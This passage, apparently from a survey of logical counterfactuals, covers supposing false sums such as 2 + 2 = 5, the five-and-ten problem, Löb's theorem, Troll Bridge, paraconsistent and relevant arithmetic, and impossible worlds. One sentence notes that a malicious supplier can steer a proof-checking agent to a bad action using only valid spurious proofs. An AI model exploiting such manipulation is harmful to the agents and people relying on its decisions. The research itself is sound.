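| 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0) | 2 + 0 is still 2, but 2 + 1 is 4, and all later sums are one too large |
| 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) | 2 + 1 is still 3, but 2 + 3 is 6, and all later sums are one too large |
| If 4 = 5, then 3 = 4 | 4 is the largest number, and 5, 6 and the rest are all equal to it |
| 0 is not 1 | All numbers are equal |
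| Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other | 2 + 2 is both 4 and 5, but 4 is not 5 |

Each of the first three rows changes infinitely many sums, even though these rows look the most local. Each also makes 2 × 2 equal to 5, because PA defines 2 × 2 as 2 × 1 + 2. Changing 2 + 2 and no other sum would take a larger change to the rules, because we would have to give up two equations, 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) and 2 + 3 = S(2 + 2). It would also break the law of cancellation, since 2 + 2 and 2 + 3 would both be 5 although 2 is not 3.

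The fifth row drops the axiom that 0 does not come after any number. An arithmetic in which 0 is the only number is then consistent, even in classical logic. C(A) contains every equation but not "0 is not 1", so it passes the weak test for explosion resistance. However, it is useless for comparing two prices, because it makes any two prices equal.

Gärdenfors describes the same choice in a database. The database records that all European swans are white, that the bird in a trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden and that Sweden is part of Europe. When the bird turns out to be black, we must give up one of the four records, and logic alone does not determine which. If we give up the first, we must also decide whether to keep a weaker version, such as "all European swans except the one in the trap are white". Similarly, in arithmetic we could keep the second addition axiom with an exception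 for 2 + 1.

In the swan example, we can choose which beliefs to give up by comparing their importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes Gärdenfors's proposal to rank beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that we generally keep laws of nature and give up single facts. This rule gives less guidance about 2 + 2 = 5, because the axioms refute that equation without any outside fact, so we have to drop at least one law or add an exception to it.

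Keeping as many truths as possible does not help either. A set of truths is maximal if it does not entail not-A but would if any other truth were added. "Entail" here refers to pure logic, which does not fix the meaning of "+" and so leaves "2 + 2 = 5" consistent. Gärdenfors reports two theorems about deductively closed sets that show what goes wrong.

By the first theorem, adding A to a maximal set gives a verdict on every sentence, but there are far too many maximal sets for this to help. For any complete and consistent story in which 2 + 2 = 5, the actual truths that also hold in the story form a maximal set. This includes stories in which Paris is not the capital of France. The set is maximal because adding back any truth B that fails in the story, such as "Paris is the capital of France", gives not-A. The conditional "if B then not-A" is actually true, and it also holds in the story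 because B is false there, so it is already in the set. Maximality therefore does not favour stories that leave facts about France unchanged.

The second theorem concerns the cautious option of keeping only the truths that all the maximal sets share. Adding A to these truths yields only A and its logical consequences. A reasoner who supposes that 2 + 2 = 5 therefore loses the rest of arithmetic, along with unrelated facts such as the capital of France. Between these extremes, one can keep the truths shared by a selection of the maximal sets, but then one needs a way to decide which sets are best.

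### What an account can relax

Berto and colleagues give a related argument against one of the principles they attribute to Williamson. Suppose that "if A were so, A would be so" always holds, and that whatever would hold if A did is closed under classical logic. Then any contradiction counterfactually implies any other, so that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. This argument needs no assumption about locality, because the antecedent contradicts itself. No choice of D(A) could rescue such a case. With "2 + 2 = 5", whose disproof needs further premises, there is one more way out, and an account can relax any of four things:

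- The truth of the antecedent in C(A). The reasoner declines to add A itself, and perhaps explores some other hypothesis in its place. In belief revision, the corresponding rule is that a revised set of beliefs must contain the new one. The encyclopedia calls this the most controversial of the six basic rules for revision.
- Locality. The standard theory of belief revision takes this course. It keeps the new belief, closure and, where the new belief is consistent, consistency, and gives up as many old beliefs as that requires.
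- Closure. Berto and colleagues choose this option. They add impossible worlds, in which each sentence receives its truth value separately, so "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5" can both hold in a world where "4 = 5" does not. They can still keep closure for antecedents that are possible.
- Non-triviality. C(A) contains every sentence, as vacuists accept for every impossible antecedent.

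## What happens to a decision-maker when a requirement fails?

A program that weighs its options needs C(A) for every action it does not take. If C(A) is wrong, the program can reject its best option because of a valid proof. Explosion causes this in the five-and-ten problem. Sam Eisenstat found a different case, without explosion, in which supposing an action changes a fact that the action should not affect.

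### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe this choice with two short programs. The universe, U, returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent, A, knows the code of both programs and works as follows:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5, U returns x, and if A returns 10, U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
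2. If there is a proof in which x is greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the search in step 1 is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though one would expect the search to find nothing in favour of 5 and the agent to take the ten.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □P → P, where □P means "PA proves P", then PA proves P. So PA can prove that P is true if it is provable only when PA can prove P itself, even though □P → P seems harmless for any P. If P is "0 = 1", for example, then □P → P means that PA is consistent, since 0 is not 1. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

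For the two bills, let P be "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". The argument runs:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. U returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A returns 10" is false, so "if A returns 10, U returns 0" is true.
5. Both halves of P are true, so P is true.

PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □P → P and therefore, by Löb's theorem, P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

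The agent goes wrong at line 4, where it treats "if A returns 10, U returns 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the ten. The sentence is a material conditional, and it is true only because the agent does not take the ten. PA also proves the sensible conditional, "if A returns 10, U returns 10", directly from the code of U. Together the two conditionals refute "A returns 10". If C(A) contains everything PA proves once we add "A returns 10" as an axiom, it contains "U returns 0", "U returns 10" and every other sentence. It still satisfies one-way locality, because the set of all sentences always does.

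More thought does not help the agent, because its proof is valid. Experience does not help either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what it would have received. Demski and Garrabrant call such proofs spurious. After Benja Fallenstein pointed out the danger, Vladimir Slepnev constructed an agent that is vulnerable to them in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Slepnev's agent receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. A malicious supplier can therefore steer the agent to a bad action without giving it a false statement.

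The program above treats the two actions differently, because it returns 5 when it finds a suitable proof and 10 by default. An agent that treated them alike would accept the first proof it found about each action and then take the action with the higher payoff. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the 10 in this simple universe, where the sensible proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they hardly lengthen when the universe becomes harder to predict. If we replace U with a convoluted program that provably does the same thing, the spurious proof can become the shortest.

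Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the problem to the agent's knowledge of the order in which it searches for proofs. For this fairer kind of agent, the argument by Löb's theorem requires the agent to know that it would find a proof of "if I take the ten, I get 0" before any proof of "if I take the ten, I get 10".

An agent with more modest aims avoids the problem. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein considers an agent that acts as soon as it can prove that some action reaches a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. The agent relies only on a conditional about the action it then takes, so the antecedent and the conclusion are both true. The problem returns if the agent has a fallback option and departs from it only for something provably better, because it must then reason about an option it will not take.

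### Adding uncertainty

Real machines are never quite certain what they will do. This uncertainty removes one difficulty, since the agent can at least calculate its expected payoff conditional on taking the ten, though people often suggest that it solves the whole problem.

The answer may still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning and likely to have other problems, so it expects going right to turn out badly. An agent that goes left for this reason has not compared the paths themselves. The original argument can also work when the agent is uncertain. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the whole argument within that 95%.

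Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what happens. This often works, provided the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment. But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that applies to be a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a rare random theft, or may not think it worth punishing. The agent would then conclude from its experiment that stealing is worthwhile, even though the interviewer would not hire an agent that stole deliberately.

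### Acting against any proof of one's own action

Vladimir Nesov proposed a stranger remedy, which Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls playing chicken with the universe. UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's forerunner of functional decision theory. The agent follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
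2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The agent never uses the first step, although the step looks perverse. Suppose that PA proved "if A returns 10, U returns 0". PA also proves "if A returns 10, U returns 10", so it would prove that the agent does not return 10. The agent would then return 10 by step 1, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA proves only truths, it does not prove the spurious conditional, and the agent returns 10.

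We can prove from outside PA that the agent takes the ten, but PA can't. If PA could, it would also prove that the agent does not take the five, and step 1 would make the agent take the five. The rule therefore keeps explosion but prevents PA from refuting any of the agent's available actions, so the agent never has to reason from a refuted one.

That protection does not extend to judging other programs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and returns the first one that PA proves would lead to that outcome. Suppose High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and we ask the procedure for the best action available to a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". Soares and Fallenstein note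 in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) that the procedure will name Med as the best action if it considers Med before High.

The same procedure succeeds when it reasons about itself. If PA proved that the procedure does not return Med, PA would also prove that Med leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then return either Med or another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome. Returning Med would contradict what PA had proved. If it returned another action, the conditional about that action would have a true antecedent, so the procedure really would get the best outcome. Searching from the best outcome downwards has the same effect as Nesov's rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, the only way to guarantee the best available payoff is to start the search for each action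 with the highest possible outcome, or with a fictitious value above all possible outcomes.

Benson-Tilsen still does not consider the rule a satisfactory solution. The agent protects itself by undermining its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. Both Slepnev's and Benson-Tilsen's agents also need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, because they must know when a proof does not exist. If an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the obvious counterpart to the rule is to take any action that has probability 0. In one framework that Benson-Tilsen considers, this may guarantee such actions only an infinitesimal probability.

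### Eisenstat's universe

Ensuring that PA never refutes the antecedent prevents explosion, but Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this is not enough. The conjecture in the title was a proposal to recognise genuine consequences by the length of their proofs.

The agent can take action 1 or action 2. Its payoffs are:

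| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10". Otherwise it takes action 2. No ordinary program could check whether PA is consistent, but the language of arithmetic can express PA's consistency, so PA can prove statements about this universe. Since PA is consistent, action 1 seems to be worth 10.

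PA nevertheless proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0". Eisenstat's argument, slightly shortened, can be carried out inside PA:

1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1.
2. It does so only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10".
3. PA can verify any successful search, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. From lines 2 and 3, PA proves that the payoff is 10.
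5. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
6. By Gödel's theorem, PA is inconsistent.
7. The payoff is therefore 0.

Since PA is actually consistent, line 6 tells us that the agent does not take action 1. It takes action 2 and receives 5.

PA can't prove this conclusion. By Gödel's theorem, adding the false sentence "PA is inconsistent" to PA does not produce a contradiction, so some structures satisfy both PA and that sentence. These structures contain extra, infinitely large numbers, one of which satisfies PA's definition of a code for a proof of 0 = 1. In such a structure PA "proves" everything, so the agent's search succeeds and it takes action 1. "The agent takes action 1" is therefore consistent with PA, although it is false.

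If C(A) is what PA proves from this antecedent, it does not contain 0 = 1, and it passes the weak test of explosion resistance. But it contains "PA is inconsistent". Whether anyone can derive a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic should not depend on which action an agent takes, so two-way locality fails, and so does strong explosion resistance. Because C(A) is consistent, the agent finds no contradiction in it that might alert it to the problem.

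This verdict relies on a notion of dependence other than provability. If a sentence depended on A whenever PA together with A proved or refuted it, the consistency of PA would belong to D(A), and there would be no failure. Eisenstat objects that the argument runs "causally backwards". The agent acts because its search succeeds, but line 2 infers the successful search from the action. We may reason this way when we learn that someone has acted, but it is a poor way to work out what an action would lead to. Pearl's surgery avoids the mistake for physical causes, but Eisenstat says that nobody yet has a good counterpart for logic.

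An agent working in PA can't know that PA is consistent, so one might argue that it shouldn't expect 10. Eisenstat allows that it might be reasonable to divide one's confidence between 10 and 0, but PA proves that the payoff would be 0.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski retold Eisenstat's results as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). A traveller wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the traveller crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The traveller gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up, and 0 for wading through the stream instead.

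In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the traveller crosses and PA is inconsistent. The traveller looks for proofs of what each action would lead to and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. Let P be "if the traveller crosses, the payoff is −10". Inside PA, the traveller can reason:

1. Suppose that PA proves P, and that the traveller crosses anyway.
2. The traveller crosses only for the sake of a better proved payoff, so PA must also prove that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
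3. PA can verify that the traveller crosses, so it proves two different payoffs for the same crossing and is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

So PA proves that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the traveller wades through the stream.

A reader of Demski's post objected that this is perfectly sane, because a traveller who crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski agrees that a traveller who insists on proof can't be blamed for staying off the bridge, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe, but he objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode. A chess player should work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it is foolish. A player who assumes that only a bad player would give up the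 queen here, and that a bad player would bungle what follows, may reject a sacrifice that wins the game.

The mistake becomes harmful when the traveller uses probabilities. Suppose it gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes, chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, and stays off the bridge in a tie. It also follows a version of Nesov's rule, which makes it take any action to which it gives probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the traveller crosses because of this rule. A sensible traveller would think this unlikely and cross.

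But suppose the traveller's logic proves that crossing leads to −10. Its expected payoff from crossing is then −10, which is worse than wading, so it would cross only because of the rule, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. A proof that crossing is bad would again make it true that crossing is bad, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The traveller therefore refuses to cross, however unlikely it thought the explosion was. It would refuse even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is now certain that the explosion would happen.

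Practice does not reliably fix this. Demski considers a learner that sometimes acts at random and uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The learner faces a long series of bridges, and the troll also punishes random crossings. It may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, but eventually it notices the proof and stops crossing. Demski states this result without giving the details.

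A learner that uses trial and error without logical reasoning can also do badly if the troll punishes its experiments. But if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses, finds that it was right and keeps crossing. Demski considers this failure a different problem, since Troll Bridge is disturbing because the traveller refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start.

All of Demski's examples involve some version of Nesov's rule. A troll can use the rule against an agent, but agents without it are exposed to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. He allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, in which case any agent that reasons logically will be vulnerable to arguments of this kind.

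### Demski's attempted compromise

The traveller goes wrong by treating "if I cross, the payoff is −10" as settling what would happen if it crossed. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers giving the agent separate counterfactual expectations, which need not follow from what it can prove. The agent could then prove that crossing leads to −10 and still expect to get 10 if it crossed. Even with a proof that crossing is bad, it might cross without anything having gone wrong, so the argument by Löb's theorem fails.

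Demski credits this approach to Eisenstat and compares it to probability theory. The laws of probability rule out inconsistent combinations of beliefs, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Similarly, a theory of counterfactuals might set only a few rules and allow many different expectations. The basic rule is that if A is true, and B would be true if A were, then B is true.

This blocks the bad argument but puts very few constraints on what the agent concludes from false antecedents. An agent may expect the bridge to hold if it crosses, but the basic rule would also let it expect the bridge to collapse, or PA to become inconsistent. The rule therefore permits locality but does not require it. Explosion need not occur either, because the agent gives up closure and so no longer has to accept everything that PA proves from the supposition.

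Demski rejects such a permissive theory because of a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone finds acceptable individually but that lose money overall. Demski argues that he can construct one against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations, which evidential decision theorists use. Roughly, someone who puts two prices on the same thing can be made to buy it at the higher price and sell it at the lower one. Eisenstat, who had favoured the permissive theory for some time, came to accept the argument.

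Conditional expectations have to follow proofs, so if counterfactual expectations must equal them, it seems the traveller must again be sure that the bridge would explode. Letting the traveller be slightly careless about logic might get it across, but this would be unsatisfying because it would have no principled reason to be careless at the bridge and strict elsewhere.

Demski's solution is to require the two kinds of expectation to agree in reality but not in every hypothetical situation. Suppose the traveller expects 10 from crossing and 0 from wading, on both ways of reckoning. If its logic proved that crossing leads to −10, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The traveller acts on the counterfactual expectation, so it would cross because crossing looked good. The troll would then have no reason to blow up the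 bridge, and the payoff would be 10. A proof that crossing is bad therefore no longer makes crossing bad, so Löb's theorem no longer yields such a proof. Without that proof, the conditional expectation never actually falls, so the two expectations continue to agree and nobody can exploit a difference between them.

A more determined troll might blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differed. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who decides differently from an evidential decision theorist. Evidential decision theorists don't cross, so nobody could cross this bridge safely, and refusing would no longer be a mistake.

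The example assumes that the two expectations agree, but Demski had no theory that would make them agree. He proposed a "restrictive" counterfactual decision theory but did not specify its extra rules. The rules would make the two expectations converge as the agent learned, at least where it got good feedback. They could not make counterfactual expectations follow every proof, or the traveller would be stuck again.

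Newcomb's problem shows why they are hard to find. Demski shrinks the prizes to $1 and $10 and makes the predictor perfect. Let p be the agent's probability that it will take one box. Two hypotheses compete for its confidence:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The choice does not affect the prediction | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| The prediction matches the choice | 10 | 1 |

The second hypothesis correctly predicts the result of whatever the agent actually does. But suppose that the agent mostly believes the first hypothesis, takes one box as an experiment and finds $10. It knows that the $10 was there, so it concludes that taking both boxes would have brought $11. No later event can test this belief, because the occasion has passed. Demski therefore suspects that a permissive agent could favour the first hypothesis forever, although he leaves this to be verified.

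Demski suggests finding further rules for counterfactual expectations that favour the second hypothesis without bringing back the Troll Bridge argument. Alternatively, the expectations could be based on a new kind of conditional bet, which is refunded if its condition turns out false. With refunds, the second hypothesis would lose nothing on actions the agent did not take. However, these bets can avoid the Troll Bridge argument only if their value does not automatically change when someone proves that the condition implies the outcome. The usual definition of conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), requires this change. Philosophers already make exceptions to this definition when P(A) is 0, but Demski would have to abandon it in ordinary cases as well. He also expects that such an agent would still need Nesov's rule, since refunded bets provide no information about an action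 that has no chance of occurring.

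## Do logics that tolerate contradiction meet both requirements?

Demski's agent avoids explosion by not accepting everything it can prove from a supposition. Another approach is to accept everything that follows but change the logic so that less follows from a contradiction. In minimal logic, which drops only the explosion rule, 2 + 2 = 5 still implies every sentence of arithmetic, but other logics make deeper changes.

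Carnielli and Marcos, in *A Taxonomy of C-systems*, call a theory contradictory if some sentence and its negation both follow from it, and trivial if every sentence follows from it. In classical logic every contradictory theory is trivial, but a paraconsistent logic allows some that are not. Carnielli and Marcos imagine someone who asks two people whether Dick lives in Arizona and gets one yes and one no. The questioner knows that one of them is wrong, but has no reason to believe every sentence.

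They also quote the logician Alfred Tarski, who doubted that a weaker logic would make contradictory theories acceptable, because such a theory must contain a false sentence. Tarski's worry matters less here, since anyone who supposes that 2 + 2 = 5 is deliberately exploring a falsehood.

### A third truth value

Graham Priest's "logic of paradox", or LP, lets a sentence be true only, false only, or both. "Not" swaps truth and falsehood, so the negation of a sentence that is both is also both. "A or B" takes the better of its two values, and "both" ranks between true and false. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true (true only, or both) whenever all its premises are. The table shows what happens when B is false only:

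| A | not-A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true only | false only | false only | true only |
| both | both | false only | both |
| false only | true only | false only | false only |

In the middle row, A and not-A are at least true and B is not, so B does not follow from A and not-A. The row also shows that the usual proof of explosion fails at disjunctive syllogism, the step that infers B from "A or B" and not-A. The earlier step, from A to "A or B", is still valid.

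LP makes one-way locality easy to satisfy. A classical reasoner who supposes that 2 + 2 = 5 must drop many truths to avoid explosion. In LP, C(A) can keep all of them, because it can contain both "2 + 2 = 5" and "2 + 2 is not 5" without explosion.

In exchange, LP loses rules that people use all the time. In the middle row, A is both true and false, and B is only false. The material conditional "if A then B" amounts to "not-A or B", so it is both true and false as well, and we can't infer B from A and "if A then B". Someone who knows that the cheaper fare is the train or the bus, and then learns that it is not the train, can't conclude that it is the bus without also ruling out that "it is the train" is both true and false. Beall, Hughes and Vandegrift (2013), in *Glutty theories and the logic of antinomies*, give a common reason for accepting this loss, which is that we will probably end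 up with inconsistent beliefs at some point and would like to go on reasoning when we do.

### Relevant implication

Relevant logicians object to explosion because its conclusion may have nothing to do with its premises. Their implication, written →, obeys a variable-sharing condition, under which A → B is a law of logic only if A and B share a sentence letter. "(A and not-A) → B" fails this condition, and so does "B → (A or not-A)", although LP allows the inference from B to "A or not-A".

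The best-known relevant logic, R, drops disjunctive syllogism, as LP does. It also drops the law A → (B → A), by which anything implies a truth. Since C → C is a law, A → (B → A) would give us B → (C → C), even though B isn't used to derive C → C. Ichikura's proof that 0 = 1 implies everything relied on unused premises like B, so R blocks a step that weaker logics allowed. R's → still lets us infer B from A and A → B, which LP's material conditional does not.

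The variable-sharing condition applies only to pure logic. The axioms of arithmetic connect every number to every other and can restore links between equations that seem unrelated.

### What still follows from a false sum

In LP, we can suppose that 2 + 2 = 5, keep every truth of arithmetic and still avoid 0 = 1. A model with five objects is enough to show this. The objects 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for themselves, while 4 stands for itself and every larger number, so adding 1 to 4 gives 4 again. Equations take these values:

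- 0 = 0, 1 = 1, 2 = 2 and 3 = 3 are true only.
- Equations between different objects, such as 0 = 1, are false only.
- 4 = 4 is both, because the object 4 stands for many different numbers.

Both sides of "2 + 2 = 5" denote the object 4, so the equation is both true and false. Every truth of ordinary arithmetic remains true, though it may also be false. This is easy to check for equations and their negations, and it carries over to sentences built from them with "and", "or", "every" and "some".

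But 7 = 12 is now at least true as well. A different model would not help, because 2 + 2 = 5 gives 4 = 5, and adding 1 to both sides gives 5 = 6, 6 = 7 and so on. We could stop this only by refusing to substitute equals for equals. C(A) therefore passes weak explosion resistance and one-way locality, but it fails strong explosion resistance and two-way locality if "7 = 12" does not depend on what 2 + 2 is. The traveller comparing fares is no better off than before, because 40 = 55 under this supposition and each fare is less than the other.

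In the 1970s, Robert Meyer built an arithmetic on R, called R#, whose axioms are those of PA with → as the conditional. In *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly* (Meyer 2021), a long paper published only after his death, Meyer wants us to be free to ask what would happen if 0 were equal to 2. He thinks it gratuitous to conclude that 0 would then equal 1, since on a two-hour clock 0 and 2 coincide while 0 and 1 remain distinct. *Relevant Arithmetic* (Meyer 2021), a short note from 1976, combines this clock with three truth values to show that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of R#.

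*A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (Slaney, 2024) gives an exact rule for which equations imply which. In R#, a = b implies c = d if and only if a − b divides c − d. For example, if 0 = 2, multiplying both sides by 3 gives 0 = 6, and adding 1 gives 1 = 7. Arithmetic on a clock shows that no other equations follow. On a five-hour clock, 0 = 5 is true, and so is every equation between numbers that differ by a multiple of 5, but 0 = 1 is false.

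By this rule 2 + 2 = 5 is as bad as a false sum can be, because 4 and 5 differ by 1, and 1 divides everything. Every equation follows from it, just as every equation follows from 0 = 1. The damage extends beyond equations:

1. 0 = 1 implies every equation.
2. One of these is 0 = 0, which in R# implies every theorem, including "0 is not 1".
3. Since 0 = 1 also makes 0 equal to any number a and 1 equal to any number b, we can substitute to get "a is not b".
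4. Every equation and every negated equation therefore follows, and so does every sentence that we can build from them with "and", "or", "every" and "some".

R# thus lets us derive every sentence in the ordinary language of arithmetic from 2 + 2 = 5. The sentences we can't derive all contain the symbol →, such as "(0 is not 0) → (2 + 2 = 4)". Slaney describes a model of the axioms with a single number, in which 0 = 1 counts as true and this conditional does not, so 0 = 1 can't imply it. C(A) passes the weak test because of sentences like this, but they don't help someone who wants to know what a sum would be.

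Meyer's arithmetic, R#, does better with 2 + 2 = 6. All even numbers become equal, and so do all odd numbers, but no even number equals an odd one. As in minimal logic, every negated equation follows, including "3 + 3 is not 6". R# proves neither that 0 = 2 implies 0 = 1 nor the negation of that implication. In *“Strenge” Arithmetics*, Meyer and Restall (1999) show that this remains true even after one adds a rule for inferring a general law from its infinitely many instances. Using a different relevant logic, they construct an arithmetic that affirms the negation.

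Fractions cause more serious trouble. If 4 = 6, then 4/6 = 1. But 4/6 is the same fraction as 2/3, so 2/3 = 1 and 2 = 3. Slaney concludes that no theory of fractions can keep the usual laws of equality and the usual test for equal fractions without adding new implications between whole numbers. Harvey Friedman and Meyer showed in 1992 that R# also fails to prove some theorems of PA. Slaney repairs both faults with one extra axiom, which says that if 0 comes after any number, then 0 = 1. Every false equation then implies that all numbers are equal, so the advantage with 2 + 2 = 6 disappears.

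Dropping contraction, the law that lets a reasoner use the same premise twice, weakens R further. Without it, a = b implies c = d only if a and b differ by the same amount as c and d. The supposition 0 = 1 still implies 1 = 2, but it does not imply 0 = 2, because deriving that requires both 0 = 1 and 1 = 2, which uses the supposition twice. The weaker arithmetic can still prove substantial results. Slaney derives the irrationality of the square root of 2 without contraction in *On the irrationality of the square root of 2*.

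The table compares the equations that each system yields.

| System | If 2 + 2 = 5 | If 2 + 2 = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PA with classical logic | All numbers are equal | All numbers are equal |
| True arithmetic with LP | All numbers from 4 up are equal | From 4 up, all even numbers are equal and all odd numbers are equal |
| R# | All numbers are equal | All even numbers are equal and all odd numbers are equal |
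| R# without contraction | Any two numbers that differ by 1 are equal | Any two numbers that differ by 2 are equal |

The last row looks the most local because it lists only what the false equation itself implies. Restall, Slaney and Meyer (1998) prove in *Linear Arithmetic Desecsed* that in this arithmetic a false equation never implies a true one. So if C(A) contains only what A implies, it lacks even 0 = 0, and one-way locality fails. If we restore the truths by adding A to them as a further axiom, we can use A as often as we like. We can then combine 4 = 5 with 5 = 6 to get 4 = 6, and by continuing we can again prove that all numbers are equal.

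### Impossible worlds

Philosophers who want finer control give up closure and add impossible worlds to the possible ones. In *Counterpossibles, Consequence and Context*, Nolan keeps the closest-worlds account of counterfactuals but accepts, for every impossible combination of propositions, a world where only those propositions are true. If "0 = 1" is not true at one of the closest worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, then the counterfactual "if 2 + 2 were 5, 0 would equal 1" is false.

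This avoids explosion trivially, because for any sentence we don't want, we can choose a world that omits it. Here we chose a world that contains 2 + 2 = 5 but omits 0 = 1, without finding a mistake in the derivation of the second from the first.

Locality then depends entirely on which worlds count as closest. For any set of sentences that contains A, we can stipulate that the closest A-world is the one where exactly those sentences are true, which makes that set C(A). The theory of impossible worlds allows C(A) to contain all the unaffected truths and no unaffected falsehoods, which satisfies two-way locality. It also allows C(A) to contain only "2 divides 17" and "2 + 2 = 5", which violates locality.

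The most obvious ordering, which puts worlds closer if they differ from ours in fewer sentences, gives a poor result. The smallest change is to add A to the actual truths and leave everything else alone, so the closest world where 2 divides 17 is one where 17 is still prime and 2 still does not divide it. This C(A) passes all four tests, but an agent who reasoned this way in Newcomb's problem would treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes.

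Nolan named a general condition on the ordering, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which requires every possible world to be closer to any given possible world than any impossible world is. Nolan rejects the condition, while Berto and colleagues accept it. If it holds, we never consult impossible worlds when an antecedent is possible, so ordinary counterfactuals behave as before. It can't help with the fare program, because every world where the program returns "bus" for 40 and 55 is impossible, and the condition does not rank impossible worlds against each other.

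Nolan relies on conversational context for that ranking. "If wishes were horses, beggars would ride" sounds right when we think about how easy it is to wish. When we think about what horses cost, it sounds just as right to say that beggars could no longer afford wishes. Each context makes different similarities important. Nolan offers no complete theory of how context does this, and suspects that one would have to be at least as complex as a general theory of what people try to achieve in conversation. A program comparing two fares has no conversation to draw on, so its designer would have to supply the ranking. To make the ranking local, the designer would first have to know D(A).

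The philosopher Jens Christian Bjerring showed that there is very little room for impossible worlds that make a false theorem true but still respect any proof short enough for a person to follow at a glance. This limits how much we can reduce our reliance on the ranking by excluding worlds that violate such proofs.

If a world respects every one-step inference, it respects every proof, because each step in the proof preserves truth at that world. The same holds for a world that respects every inference of up to ten steps. So if the logic is classical and the world's truths contradict one another, every sentence is true there.

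A weaker requirement is that nobody can derive a contradiction from the world's truths in a few steps. Bjerring's argument shows that a complete world, one where every sentence or its negation is true, can't meet this requirement either if a long proof derives a contradiction from its truths. If every line of the proof is true at the world, so is the contradiction. Otherwise, the proof has a first line that isn't true there. That line follows in one step from lines that are true, and its negation is true by completeness, so a contradiction is one step away.

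The derivation from 2 + 2 = 5 to 0 = 1 illustrates this. In a complete world where 2 + 2 = 5, it might be true that 4 = 5 and 3 = 4 but false that 2 = 3. That world then contains "3 = 4", "2 is not 3" and, if it keeps the instances of PA's axioms, "if 3 = 4, then 2 = 3". These sentences obviously conflict. We could hide the conflict by leaving it open at that world whether 2 = 3. But if "2 is not 3" is a truth outside D(A), a C(A) drawn from that world lacks it, and one-way locality fails.

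Berto and colleagues also mention the option of making impossible worlds obey some weaker logic. If that logic is LP with the usual rules for equality, then all numbers from 4 up are again equal in any world where 2 + 2 = 5 is true and the truths of arithmetic still hold.

### Are all these conditionals true anyway?

Vacuists think that none of this machinery is needed. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that their view follows from the way philosophers ordinarily explain conditionals:

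1. The truth of "if A were so, B would be so" depends only on the possible worlds where A is true and on which of those are worlds where B is true. What happens where A is false is beside the point.
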